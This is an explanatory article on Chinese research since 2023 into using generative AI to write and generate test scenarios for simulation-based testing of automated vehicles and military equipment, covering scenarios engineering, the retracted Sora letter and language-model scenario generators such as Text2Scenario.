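# Generative AI for Test Scenarios in Chinese Simulation-Based Testing since 2023

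## Simulation-based testing and the Chinese institutions behind it

In simulation-based testing, engineers run a vehicle, weapon, robot or piece of software, called the system under test, inside a computer model of its surroundings. They give the simulator a test scenario, a description of place, actors, conditions and events precise enough to run, and compare the system's behaviour with a requirement. The method is older than machine learning, but it matters more for systems that learn their behaviour from data, because nobody can tell by inspecting a trained network how it will respond to a situation absent from its training.

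Since 2023 Chinese researchers have proposed using generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or video from patterns in their training data, for parts of this work. The models would write scenarios, build virtual environments and look for cases in which the system fails. The proposals come from vehicle testing, combat simulation and the evaluation of military equipment. Most published experiments involve driving, and a good result in a driving simulator is not evidence that a method works for weapons testing. The open military literature consists largely of proposals and small experiments.

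### Why tests move into simulators

Dangerous events are rare, so observing them takes a great deal of driving. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that an automated vehicle as safe as a human driver would cover about 100 million miles per fatal event. One car driving nonstop at 60 miles an hour would need about 190 years to cover that distance, and a single event is not enough to estimate a rate reliably. They estimate that validating safety at the human level takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

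Rarity also makes the data from all this driving less useful. Liu and Feng divide events into ordinary ones, which on average contribute nothing to the quantity of interest, and critical ones, which make up a share ρ of all events. Under an independence assumption, they prove that an estimate averaged over all events has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that keeps only the critical events' contribution. If one event in a million is critical, the first estimate needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. The theorem concerns the gradients used in training, but it suggests that testers, too, should select dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur.

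A simulator lets testers run hand-picked dangerous scenarios without putting anyone at risk, but the failure rate in those scenarios is not the failure rate on the road. Statisticians can reweight the results to correct for the selection, but the variance of the correction can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Liu and Feng say this is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

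Chinese sources give more practical reasons. Zhao (2023), in *Research progress in testing and evaluation technologies for autonomous driving*, a review by a team at Chang'an University, lists high cost, long duration and low coverage as the faults of tests in real traffic. The review is no advertisement for simulators either. It finds existing tools inadequate for vehicles at Level 3 and above, and it rates the development of virtual simulation as low. (At Level 3 the car drives itself but a person must take over on request; at Level 4 it copes without that person inside its permitted conditions.)

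On the military side, *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (Zhong, Zhang and Wu, 2024) reports shorter test cycles and lower costs than with live equipment, based on a trial with one unnamed item. *Digital Application of Equipment System Test and Evaluation Based on Digital Twin* (Dang, Yu and Yang, 2024) argues that tests on real hardware no longer meet the needs of complex equipment, and uses a satellite as a case study.

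In August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires manufacturers to run simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). TechNode identifies it as GB 44721-2026 and says it replaces a recommended standard from 2024.

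### One test, from requirement to verdict

*SceML* (2021), a paper on a graphical tool for modelling scenarios, gives the example of a car turning right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street. Suppose the requirement being tested is that the car must always leave the bicycle at least one metre of room.

The requirement applies only within the car's operational design domain. CSAE (2025), a draft standard from the China Society of Automotive Engineers, repeats the national definition of this domain as the external conditions, set at design time, in which the driving function is meant to work. Typical conditions are road, traffic, weather and light. If the domain excludes snow, a test at a snowy intersection checks whether the car declines to drive itself, and the one-metre rule does not apply.

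Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced these levels. A functional scenario is written in words so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter.

| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
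|---|---|---|---|
| Place | An intersection | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m | Lane width 3.0 m |
| System under test | Car takes right turn | Speed 1.0–2.0 m/s | Speed 1.3 m/s |
| Other road user | Bicycle crosses street | Speed 0.8–1.2 m/s | Speed 1.0 m/s |

Only the concrete scenario can be run. The logical scenario can also include probability distributions and conditions, such as that an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes. Each added parameter multiplies the number of concrete scenarios it covers. In steps of 0.1, the three ranges above give 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios, and five more parameters with ten values each would bring the count to 60.5 million.

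The term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes. For example, a scenario with a bicycle "at 1.0 m/s" might specify only its starting speed, or it might specify its entire path.

The tester writes the scenario in a scenario description language, a formal notation that a simulator can execute. OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard, is the usual choice for driving, and Scenic is another option. The same concrete scenario can also be run on a test track. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) defines executable scenarios to include both simulation models and real tests.

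Menzel and his co-authors point out that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, requires a test case to include the expected behaviour, an identifier, a reference to the item being tested, preconditions, environmental conditions and time-stamped inputs. The test oracle is the rule, person or model that determines whether the system passed, based on the expected behaviour.

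The simulator then advances in small time steps. At each step the car's software receives the simulated surroundings and returns steering and braking. If the bicycle brakes or swerves in reply, this is a closed-loop test. Afterwards the tester reduces the run to a number, here the smallest gap between car and bicycle. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) puts this step in general form. A function f assigns a safety value to each set of traffic conditions X, a threshold γ marks the limit, and the quantity to estimate is

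p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ),

the probability of falling to the limit or below it when conditions follow the distribution P₀. With γ at one metre, a run with a gap of 0.7 metres fails. The share of failing runs estimates p, provided the runs follow P₀. If P₀ does not resemble real traffic, neither does the answer.

A number is used instead of a plain check for correct driving because it isn't always clear what counts as correct. The 2018 paper considers a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Whether that is correct depends on who else was in danger and on what the specification forbids.

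Military tests follow a similar order from a different starting point. *A digital design method for system test based on mission engineering* begins with the mission and derives measures for the mission, the combat activities and the equipment in turn. These steps can be poorly connected. Lu, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *体系设计与仿真数据贯通研究*, a study of connecting design data with simulation data, complain that current projects keep the two separate, so a simulation cannot be used to check the design it came from. Their worked example is equipment for battlefield search and rescue.

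### Where the older ways of writing scenarios run short

Experts still write scenarios by hand for well-understood functions. This becomes impractical for what *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023) calls intelligence testing, where the vehicle must act sensibly across broad and loosely defined situations. Such testing needs more scenarios than any team can write, and testers waste time on easy ones that reveal nothing.

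Recorded traffic can supply scenarios that nobody has to write. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracts concrete scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways, organised around the UN rules for automated lane keeping. A strong advantage of such scenarios is that they actually happened. But crashes are as rare in recordings as on the road, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, add that collection is expensive, that roadside sensors cover only one area, and that many large datasets are private. Simple replay can also produce false collisions, because the recorded cars do not react to the system under test. If the system brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind it continues along its original path and can run into it.

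Rules and sampling can produce many scenarios with little effort. In combinatorial testing, for example, an algorithm picks a small set of cases that covers every combination of values for any two or three parameters. Zhou and colleagues find that rule-based methods scale badly as the number of parameters grows, that formal descriptions of traffic lag behind changes in the law, and that sampled scenarios can look diverse without resembling real driving. They consider these older methods well suited to regulated places such as motorways but not to rare or highly interactive events in cities.

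A grid, the most obvious way to sample, can miss critical scenarios that fall between its steps. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier work in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it contained. In the bicycle example, the worst case might occur at a car speed of 1.34 m/s, which lies between two steps.

### What the generative models produce

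Three kinds of model appear repeatedly in the Chinese proposals. Many of these models are foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

The text a tester needs from a language model is a scenario file, or a structured description that another program turns into one. Zhou and colleagues sort the uses of these models into five jobs, from interpreting a person's request, through extracting facts from accident reports, to writing a file that runs directly. They warn that a generated scenario may read coherently but contain a trajectory that no vehicle could drive.

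A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image, a video clip or a set of trajectories remains. A world model predicts how a scene will change, given its past and the actions taken in it. This makes it useful for closed-loop tests, because it can show what happens if the car brakes, whereas a finished clip shows the same events whatever the car does.

For the right turn, a language model could write the OpenSCENARIO file, a diffusion model could generate camera images of the intersection at dusk or a plausible path for the bicycle, and a world model could generate the next seconds of video after the car slows down. Any of these outputs can look like a valid test without being one. The earlier reviews that Zhou and colleagues compare all name scenario validation as a major challenge and cite the lack of standard quality measures.

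### Parallel testing

In parallel testing, a physical system and its simulated counterpart run together and correct each other. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits the initial concept to Wang and colleagues and describes a repeating exchange between a real test ground and a virtual one, intended to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a car that was turning left at a T-junction when its safety operator took over, slowed down and let the oncoming vehicle pass at 19 km/h. The platform continued the test in simulation with the algorithm still in control, where the car turned first and the other vehicle slowed to yield. The paper treats this as a sign that the takeover was inappropriate, which follows only if a real driver would have yielded as the simulated one did. In *From Optimizable to Interactable* (2026), virtual vehicles go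 beyond mirroring physical ones and interact with them directly as independent participants.

### Who publishes

The parallel-testing work traces back to the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Fei-Yue Wang has long worked. Wang and his collaborators also started scenarios engineering, a programme that uses scenarios as the basis for building, testing and certifying AI.

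Universities with strong vehicle departments produce much of the driving research. The Chang'an University review received funding from the National Key Research and Development Program. The survey by Zhou and colleagues comes mainly from Graz University of Technology in Austria, but has a co-author at Jilin University's national laboratory for automotive chassis, so it is not always clear which papers count as Chinese.

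Testing institutes and government bodies, including the ministry behind the 2026 standard, write the rules. Local efforts include the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第2部分*, a standard for closed-track tests of driverless delivery vehicles. Its 21 drafting bodies include research institutes of the transport and public security ministries, Tsinghua University, and companies that build the vehicles, such as Baidu and Pony.ai. *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes from a vehicle testing institute and discusses the national track-test standard, which sets procedures and pass conditions.

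Military authors publish from academies, numbered units and test ranges. *Determination method of sample size for digital equipment performance evaluation* (Jia, Pan and Cheng, 2026) lists contact addresses at the National University of Defense Technology. Zhong and colleagues belong to Unit 63966 of the People's Liberation Army, in Beijing. *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal* (Tang, 2024) comes from Unit 32200 in Jinzhou. *数字化试验仿真模型验证方法验证分辨率研究* (Ning, 2025), a study of how finely a validation method can assess a simulation model, comes from the Huayin Ordnance Test Center.

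Defence industry institutes often publish papers jointly with universities. *Storage life evaluation method for missile-borne products* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes from a test centre of the aerospace and missile industry and Beihang University. Beihang is also the main affiliation of Tao, Zhang and colleagues, who wrote *Theories and key technologies of digital experiment and validation for aerospace equipment*. Lu and colleagues work at the North China Institute of Computer Systems Engineering.

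### What open publications can show about military practice

These military and defence-industry papers concern digital testing and evaluation in general, not generative models. They are good evidence of which organisations work on the problem and what their authors find lacking. Tang writes that current testing and appraisal cannot meet the army's needs. Xiong and Li (2025), in *Digital twin battlefield*, write that present combat simulation models are slow to capture the situation and use physical models that cannot update. Authors seeking support for a new method have reason to stress such faults, though similar complaints from several institutions carry some weight.

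A paper from a numbered unit shows that someone there studied a method, but not that the unit uses it. Because of secrecy, an army may also use methods that nobody has published.

The papers vary a good deal in how much detail they give. Ning names the type of weapon, an anti-tank missile that rides a laser beam. Jia and colleagues study a tactical missile without identifying it, and give its measured outputs only as codes such as L11 and its appraisal methods as "xx". An outside reader can follow their reasoning about sample sizes but cannot check whether the inputs describe a real missile. The minimum number of live trials in their results ranges from 6 to 29 per output, so even the check on the digital model depended on physical tests.

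## Scenarios engineering as a programme for testing AI

Fei-Yue Wang and his collaborators named scenarios engineering in contrast to features engineering, which means choosing the properties of the data that a machine-learning model will use. For example, a team building an obstacle detector for trucks might choose height above ground, outline and speed, label examples by hand and train a model on them. *From Features Engineering to Scenarios Engineering for Trustworthy AI* (2022), by Xuan Li, Wang and four co-authors, proposes organising AI development around scenarios instead. It notes that some AI methods achieve high accuracy but sacrifice interpretability and reliability, which can lower users' trust and may even create catastrophic risks. Its theoretical framework has six dimensions in three pairs: intelligence and index, calibration and certification, and verification and validation.

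In *Scenarios Engineering driven Autonomous Transportation in Open-Pit Mines*, Teng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain the pairs in more detail and apply them to mining trucks. They object that hand-made labels carry human bias into the system and that manual selection cannot keep up as datasets grow. They want the model to learn from the whole scene, including the shovels, bulldozers and excavators around the truck.

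This criticism of current AI is somewhat dated, because deep networks already learn most of their features from data. The more useful part of the proposal is that developers would judge a system by the situations it can handle rather than by its average accuracy. A detector that finds 99% of the vehicles in a test set may still miss every excavator in a sandstorm if the test set contains few sandstorms.

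Scenarios engineering uses the word "scenario" more loosely than simulation engineers do, so that it also covers training data and conditions at a real site.

### The three pairs, applied to a mine

In open-pit mines, blizzards, sandstorms and heavy rain interfere with the sensors on automated trucks. The scenery is so uniform that conventional image-processing networks extract little information from it, and the available data cover some conditions much better than others. The trucks also work close to electric shovels and excavators, which makes a trained model hard to check.

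Teng and colleagues put a "scenario feature extractor" in front of the three pairs. It takes in whole mining scenes and is meant to return a representation of how the machines in them interact.

**Intelligence and index** takes the mine's driving data as input and applies six "intelligences" to it. The first three in the table are meant to enlarge or improve the data, and the other three are meant to check it.

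| Intelligence | Intended job |
|---|---|
| Parallel | Add synthetic data from artificial systems that model real behaviour |
| Cognitive | Improve preprocessing, feature extraction and the representation of knowledge |
| Federated | Combine data from several organisations under agreed contracts and incentives |
| Crypto | Protect the records with a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter |
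| Social | Look for biases and social influences in how people produced the data |
| Ecological | Examine how data sources depend on one another and on outside conditions |

This should produce a larger, checked training set and a score on each of six indexes. The indexes correspond to the programme's "6S" goals: safety in the physical world, security in the cyber world, ecological sustainability, sensitivity to individual needs, service for all, and overall smartness.

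**Calibration and certification.** Engineers begin with a trained driving model and a set of scenarios designed for the mine, each labelled with the command the truck should give. They adjust the model's parameters until its outputs lie as close as possible to those commands. The mine paper states this in words. In symbols, they minimise

D(θ) = Σₛ d(m_θ(s), cₛ),

where θ stands for the parameters, m_θ(s) is the model's command in scenario s, cₛ is the labelled command, and d measures the distance between the two. If the label asks for 5 km/h near a shovel and the model chooses 9 km/h, that scenario might contribute 4 to the sum.

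A reputable third party then confirms the calibrated system's performance and issues a certificate. Teng and colleagues require the certificate to be long-lasting and globally unique, so that it identifies one vehicle. They suggest using a non-fungible token, a unique digital record on a blockchain. Calibration and certification together produce a tuned model and its certificate.

Verification checks the system against its specification, using design analysis, testing and inspection, to determine whether the developers implemented the model correctly. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in the working mine, and produces a list of anomalies, gaps and possible improvements. To gather information for both, the paper recommends 5W2H, a management checklist covering what, why, who, when, where, how and how much.

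A truck can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification requires it to stop whenever its sensors register an obstacle within 30 metres. It may do so every time and still be useless, because the sensors register dust around a working shovel as an obstacle and the truck hardly moves.

### What the mine paper implemented

Teng and colleagues do not report running any of these steps. They name no simulator, use no dataset, give no failure rate and do not compare their framework with any other method. They also do not describe the network inside the scenario feature extractor, so another team could not rebuild it. They conclude that scenarios engineering "significantly enhances" robustness and trustworthiness, but this is a prediction because they report no measurement of either.

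The team had industry ties and earlier work to draw on. Two members list an affiliation with the company Waytous alongside their academic posts. Members had also helped produce AutoMine, a dataset for unmanned mines published in 2022, and a motion planner for mining trucks. The mine paper cites both but does not test the framework on either. A longer version appeared in a journal in 2024, and the conference paper is best read as a plan for it.

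### Which terms a tester could measure

A term is useful for testing if two teams could apply it to the same truck and expect roughly the same answer. Some of the mine paper's terms partly meet this standard.

| Term | What the mine paper specifies | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Distance between outputs and labelled commands | A distance function and an acceptable value |
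| Certification | A third-party certificate, permanent and unique | A level of performance that earns it |
| Verification | Compliance with a specification | The specification |
| Validation | Tests in the real mine against users' requirements | The requirements and a pass mark |
| Index | Six named goals | A formula or procedure for each |
| Intelligence | Six names with intended jobs | A way to tell whether each job succeeded |

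Verification, validation and calibration are long-established engineering terms, and engineers know how to measure each of them. Calibration, as the paper defines it, is the usual objective of supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce labelled answers. A truck can be unsafe even when the total distance D(θ) is low, because D(θ) may barely change if the model gives the right command in 999 scenarios and drives the truck into a shovel in the thousandth.

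Certification has a more serious gap, because an unsafe truck could carry a permanent, unique certificate. A blockchain would preserve a mistaken verdict as well as a correct one. Crypto intelligence has the same limit as a check on data, since a ledger can show that nobody has altered a record but not that the record was correct when someone entered it.

Teng and colleagues say that developers must design the indexes for each application. This looks feasible for some goals. A safety index could be the share of runs in which the truck comes too close to another machine, and a sustainability index could be fuel burned per tonne of ore. It is much harder to see how to score smartness. If the score combines the other five goals, somebody has to choose the weights, and the ranking of two trucks could depend on that choice.

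The six intelligences are the weakest part. Most of them consist of the name of a research field and a hope about what it will contribute. The paper assigns cognitive intelligence to the methods for improving data, but later lists it once among the methods for checking data, where the detailed account has social intelligence. This is probably a slip, but taking it literally would change nothing in the procedure.

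Statistics could fill the gap in certification. Suppose a certifier wants 95% confidence that a truck fails in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, with scenarios sampled from a stated distribution of mine conditions. If the runs are independent, the truck must complete about 3,000 of them without failing, because 0.999 raised to the power 2,995 is about 0.05. The certifier should also keep these scenarios separate from the ones used for calibration, since the engineers have already fitted the model to those. An outsider could then check the certified failure rate, provided the stated distribution resembled the mine.

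Defenders of the programme can reply that a mine and a city street need different safety indexes, so it would have been odd for a general framework to fix them in advance. On this view, its contribution is to connect jobs that developers often divide among separate teams. If training data, tuning, certification and site tests all refer to the same scenarios, an engineer who sees a truck fail beside a shovel can trace the failure to a shortage of shovels in the data. Lu and colleagues complain that Chinese projects keep design data and simulation data apart, which suggests that the problem is real and not confined to driving.

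The programme also requires that a third party issue the certificate and that validation take place in the actual mine. A developer who met both requirements could not declare a truck safe based only on its own simulator. Mines are a sensible place to try this because a site has boundaries and its operator knows which machines work there. A team would be far more likely to list every possible encounter between trucks and shovels in a mine than every possible encounter at a city junction.

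A site where trucks operate is a good place to test scenarios engineering. The operator could run two groups of trucks there, one developed with the framework and the other in the company's usual way, and count takeovers and near-collisions in each. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the framework is useful mainly as a checklist.

### Where generative models entered

The programme needs a very large number of scenarios, which generative models could produce, but its supporters began with existing simulators and road tests. *Advanced Scenario Generation for Calibration and Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which Xuan Li, Wang and four others published five months after ChatGPT's release, reports the first workshop on scenarios engineering, where participants discussed how to combine the approach with these existing methods. They considered ways to make simulated scenes more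 realistic in content and appearance, and to mix virtual and physical elements in road testing. For example, a real car might drive on an empty track while its software receives a simulated pedestrian, so nobody gets hurt if the car fails to stop. The letter's abstract claims that the findings demonstrate the benefits of greater realism, but it gives no figure for them.

Interest in foundation models grew over the same period. In 2023, Xuan Li, Wang and others published a scenarios engineering methodology for such models, aimed at the "metaverse", by which they mean a shared virtual environment linked to the physical one. The mine paper discusses foundation models only in its closing lines, where it calls combining them with scenarios engineering an "uncharted research direction".

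Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Driving with Big Models and Foundation Intelligence in Cyber–Physical–Social Spaces*, give generated scenarios a specific role in a larger procedure. They worry that a vehicle trained in a virtual environment may perform worse on the road than in the simulator, and that it may meet a dangerous situation it has not encountered before. Their answer builds on Wang's older ACP method (artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution).

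Engineers first build an artificial traffic system from many software agents representing cars, pedestrians and cyclists, each with its own properties and rules. They then run experiments in which each virtual environment represents a hypothetical situation. Generative tools supply these situations, which include digital versions of rare real events and events that have never happened. Models that do well in training and testing go into real vehicles. From then on, as in parallel testing, engineers treat any mismatch between the physical and artificial systems as a new problem and begin the cycle again.

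The last step gives testers an observable sign that the virtual tests have gone wrong, which scenarios engineering lacks in the mine paper. If a truck clears a junction in eight seconds in the artificial traffic but takes twelve in reality, the model of the junction needs work. Testers have to decide how large a mismatch matters. The sign also comes late for the situations that interest them most, because they can't compare a generated event with the physical system until the event has happened there.

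### The Sora letter

Sora is a video generator that OpenAI announced in February 2024. In *Sora for Scenarios Engineering of Intelligent Vehicles*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2024) discuss its potential for the programme. They expect that developers would need less physical filming and could generate more extreme scenarios, and could therefore train and test vehicles more comprehensively. For the mine, an engineer might ask Sora for a sandstorm in which an excavator reverses into the truck's path, without waiting for the weather or putting a driver in danger.

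According to the letter, Sora also has limits in representing physics accurately and in understanding cause and effect, which may reduce its value for scenarios engineering.

Both limits directly affect test results. If a generated truck stops in 20 metres on wet gravel where a real one would need 35, the driving system can pass a test it should fail. Causal errors are harder to spot. A clip might show the excavator halting just before the truck brakes, when a real excavator would have halted only in response to the braking. A system trained on many such clips could learn that excavators get out of the way by themselves.

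Video clips are also hard to use as test scenarios because they contain only pixels. A tester needs the positions and speeds of the machines and a statement of what the truck should have done, which someone has to recover from the images or supply separately. Calibration in particular depends on having the correct command for each scene.

Li and colleagues describe video generators as opening new horizons for "Imaginative Intelligence", which seems to mean a model's capacity to produce situations that nobody has recorded. Wang and colleagues similarly describe vehicles that imagine what might happen and prepare for it. This is a reasonable description of what testers want, but it does not give them a quantity to measure. Counting new scenes would give a generator a higher score for producing impossible ones, so a usable definition would have to combine novelty with a check that the scene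 could occur.

When the letter came out, OpenAI had shown Sora to the public but had not released it. General access began in December 2024. The letter is therefore an early forecast about a system that most vehicle researchers could not yet run.

### The retractions

The letter appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles*, a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). On 19 November 2024 IEEE attached an expression of concern to it, a public warning that an article is under investigation, and later retracted it. According to the *Retraction Notice* (2026), an expert committee reviewed how the journal had handled the article and found that it "did not meet IEEE requirements for independent peer review prior to acceptance". The authors disagreed with the retraction. The notice is undated, but the Beijing Institute of Technology's research portal lists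 it under 2026.

IEEE retracted at least four more articles from the same journal, in the same words and after expressions of concern of the same date:

- *Integrating Large Language Models and Metaverse in Autonomous Racing*, by Li, Xu and colleagues, whose authors disagreed. The portal lists the notice under 2026.
- *Social Radars for Social Vision of Intelligent Vehicles*, by Fan, Wang and colleagues, whose authors did not respond. The portal lists this notice under 2026 too.
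- *A Secured Vehicle Brain*, by Fan, Zeng and colleagues, whose authors did not respond. Here the portal gives 2025.
- *Advanced Air Mobility*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues, whose authors disagreed.

IEEE may have retracted more than these five. None of the five retraction notices concerns the 2023 workshop letter. The 2022 paper, the mine paper and the article by Wang and colleagues on parallel driving appeared elsewhere.

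Fei-Yue Wang is a co-author of all five retracted articles. In May 2024 the journal's website listed him as editor-in-chief. According to the site, at least two independent reviewers had examined each published article, and authors had to disclose a conflict of interest if one of them sat on the editorial board. By August 2026 the site listed Edward Tunstel of the Southwest Research Institute in that role. The retraction notices do not specify who handled the articles, which part of the review fell short or why, so they support no conclusion about anyone's motives.

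They also make no finding that the content of any article is false. The Sora letter has lost the assurance that independent specialists examined it before publication. This loss matters less than it would for a paper with experimental results, where readers rely on reviewers to question the methods, because the letter mostly sets out expectations that readers can weigh themselves. It still records what Wang's group hoped for from video generators in early 2024 and the faults they already saw in them.

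## Writing driving test scenarios with language models

A scenario file states where each road user starts, how fast it moves and what triggers its actions, which avoids one problem with using Sora's clips as tests. Writing such a file by hand is slow. *Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Beihang University, notes that even a basic car-following scenario can take more than 200 lines of code.

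Three Chinese teams use a language model to turn the tester's request into a short structured description, or into settings for a conventional tool, and ordinary code with fixed rules does the rest. The model could write the whole scenario file, but the teams avoid this because one wrong keyword can stop the simulator from loading the file.

### From a sentence to a file that runs

Suppose a tester writes, "A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked bus in the rain." The model first picks out the actors, their actions and the conditions. It then chooses a component for each from a repository of allowed values. The repository in Text2Scenario has six layers, which a model might fill in for this sentence as follows.

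| Layer | Value | Does the sentence state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Road topology | Straight road, two lanes | No |
| Transportation facilities | Broken line between the lanes, no traffic sign | No |
| Temporary changes | None | No |
| Traffic participants | Bus, parked at the right-hand edge; pedestrian, hidden by the bus, crosses the road | Yes, except for the side |
| Climate | Medium rain, daytime | Only the rain |
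| Ego vehicle (the system under test) | Car, right lane, goes forward | No |

The sentence leaves most of the table unspecified, so the model has to fill in the rest. It can use general knowledge to assume, as a person would, that a bus parks at the edge of the road. But it may also hallucinate, writing content that the request does not support or that the simulated world cannot contain.

The model writes the table as a list of field names and values, which serves as the intermediate text. A parser with fixed rules looks up the code fragment for each value and sets the fragment's parameters. The pedestrian needs a trigger (the car comes within a certain distance) and an action (she walks across at a certain speed).

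Whether the test is worth running depends on those numbers. Suppose the car travels at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. The pedestrian starts 2.8 metres from the centre of the car's path and walks at 1.4 m/s, so she reaches the centre after two seconds. The car covers 22 metres in that time, so that is a sensible trigger distance. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road, it stops in about 18 metres, four metres short of the pedestrian. A car that reacts too slowly hits her.

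With a trigger distance of 60 metres, the pedestrian leaves the lane before the car arrives, and with one of five metres, the car drives past before she reaches its path. Both files run without errors, and the car passes both tests even if its software cannot detect pedestrians.

Before the run, a program can check that the syntax is valid, that the map contains a suitable road and that no two actors start in the same place. The simulator then loads the file and hands control of the car to the system under test.

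### Three ways to build the sequence

Cai and colleagues focus on the prompt and leave the language model unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Test Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Based on Large Language Models*, train a small model further on scenario data. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Simulation Testing Method for Intelligent Vehicle Based on Large Language Model*, connect a model to a knowledge base and a set of testing tools at Jilin University.

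| | Cai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B-Chat | DeepSeek-7B, chosen over LLaMA2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | ChatGLM3-6B |
| Adaptation | Prompting | LoRA fine-tuning | P-Tuning v2 fine-tuning, retrieval and tools |
| Test material | 92 descriptions, expanded to 368 scenarios | 3,274 validation examples | 100 repetitions of the generation task |
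| Baseline | Four human engineers | The other two models, fine-tuned the same way | ChatGLM3-6B without the additions |
| Main measures | Correct fields, files that run, viewers' ratings | Overlap with reference text, engineers' ratings | Runs that complete each stage |

Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, a survey led from the Technical University of Munich, distinguish prompting, which changes only the model's input, from fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. Their summary lists 21 scenario generators built on language models, from literature up to May 2025. Fifteen use a version of GPT-4, and only one uses LoRA. Small open models like those of Chen's and Zhu's teams are therefore the exception. Chen and colleagues say they chose theirs partly because of cost and partly because of the risk of sending private data to a closed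 model.

### Text2Scenario and its repository

Cai and colleagues filled their repository from a United States classification of pre-crash situations, the industry vocabulary OpenXOntology and a Texas drivers' handbook. Their five-part prompt gives the model the role of a driving-test expert, shows it two worked examples and then walks it through a case step by step. They included the step-by-step case because the model tended to translate an oncoming car's "unprotected left turn" as "decelerate", when the driver has to yield.

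In the fourth part, the model compares its draft with the request and replaces near-synonyms with the repository's own terms. If it writes "straight forward" where the repository has "go forward", the matching code finds nothing. Finally, the system generates ten answers and takes the most common one.

A fixed procedure then assembles the file. It sets the climate and road topology first, then looks for lane markings, obstacles and vehicles that fit the chosen road. It uses the model to help split movements into simple actions. For example, "overtaking" becomes a lane change, an acceleration, another lane change and steady driving. Each action has a fragment in a library that the team wrote by hand. After the last action, an autopilot drives the vehicle to its destination.

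Of the 92 descriptions, 23 came from the United States road safety agency, 17 from China's new-car assessment programme and 52 from testing experts. GPT-4 matched human experts' labels on 92.3% of the fields, compared with 88.1% for Yi-34B-Chat and 80.4% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 got every traffic sign right, but it was less accurate on the fields that usually determine how dangerous a scenario is, scoring 74% on whether another road user should yield, accelerate or slow down, and 77% on lane changes.

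With GPT-4, 87.3% of the files ran. Cai and colleagues multiply this rate by the average field accuracy to get 80.3%, which they present as the success rate for generating accurate scenarios. The product does not measure this, because a tester who wants a particular scenario needs all 17 of its fields to be right. At most 74% of the scenarios can be fully correct, because GPT-4 got one particular field wrong in the other 26%. If errors in different fields were independent, only about 22% would be fully correct. The true share is probably between these figures, since a confusing description is likely to cause several errors at once.

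Cai and colleagues' results imply that over 80% of Yi-34B-Chat's files and about 67% of GPT-3.5's files ran. They appear to report these rates as 5.47% and 20.21%, but those figures are evidently how far each model fell behind GPT-4.

The team also added the parts of the prompt one at a time and recorded the combined score:

| Prompt | Yi-34B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.548 |
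| With worked examples | 0.485 | 0.416 | 0.656 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.644 | 0.458 | 0.685 |
| With checking | 0.642 | 0.507 | 0.765 |
| With voting | 0.734 | 0.542 | 0.803 |

The worked examples help the weaker models most, largely because they show the required format. A team that can't use GPT-4 because of cost or secrecy could close much of the gap this way.

Fifteen students then watched videos of 23 randomly chosen scenarios made with GPT-4. Their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were about 0.97 for agreement with the description and 0.95 for sensible driving. These scores look better than the field accuracy would suggest, probably for two reasons. First, a file that doesn't run produces no video to rate. Second, according to an appendix, human experts adjusted the parameters of the generated files so that road users would interact properly. The ratings therefore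 reflect the work of both the model and the experts. In the bus example, a person may have set the 22 metres.

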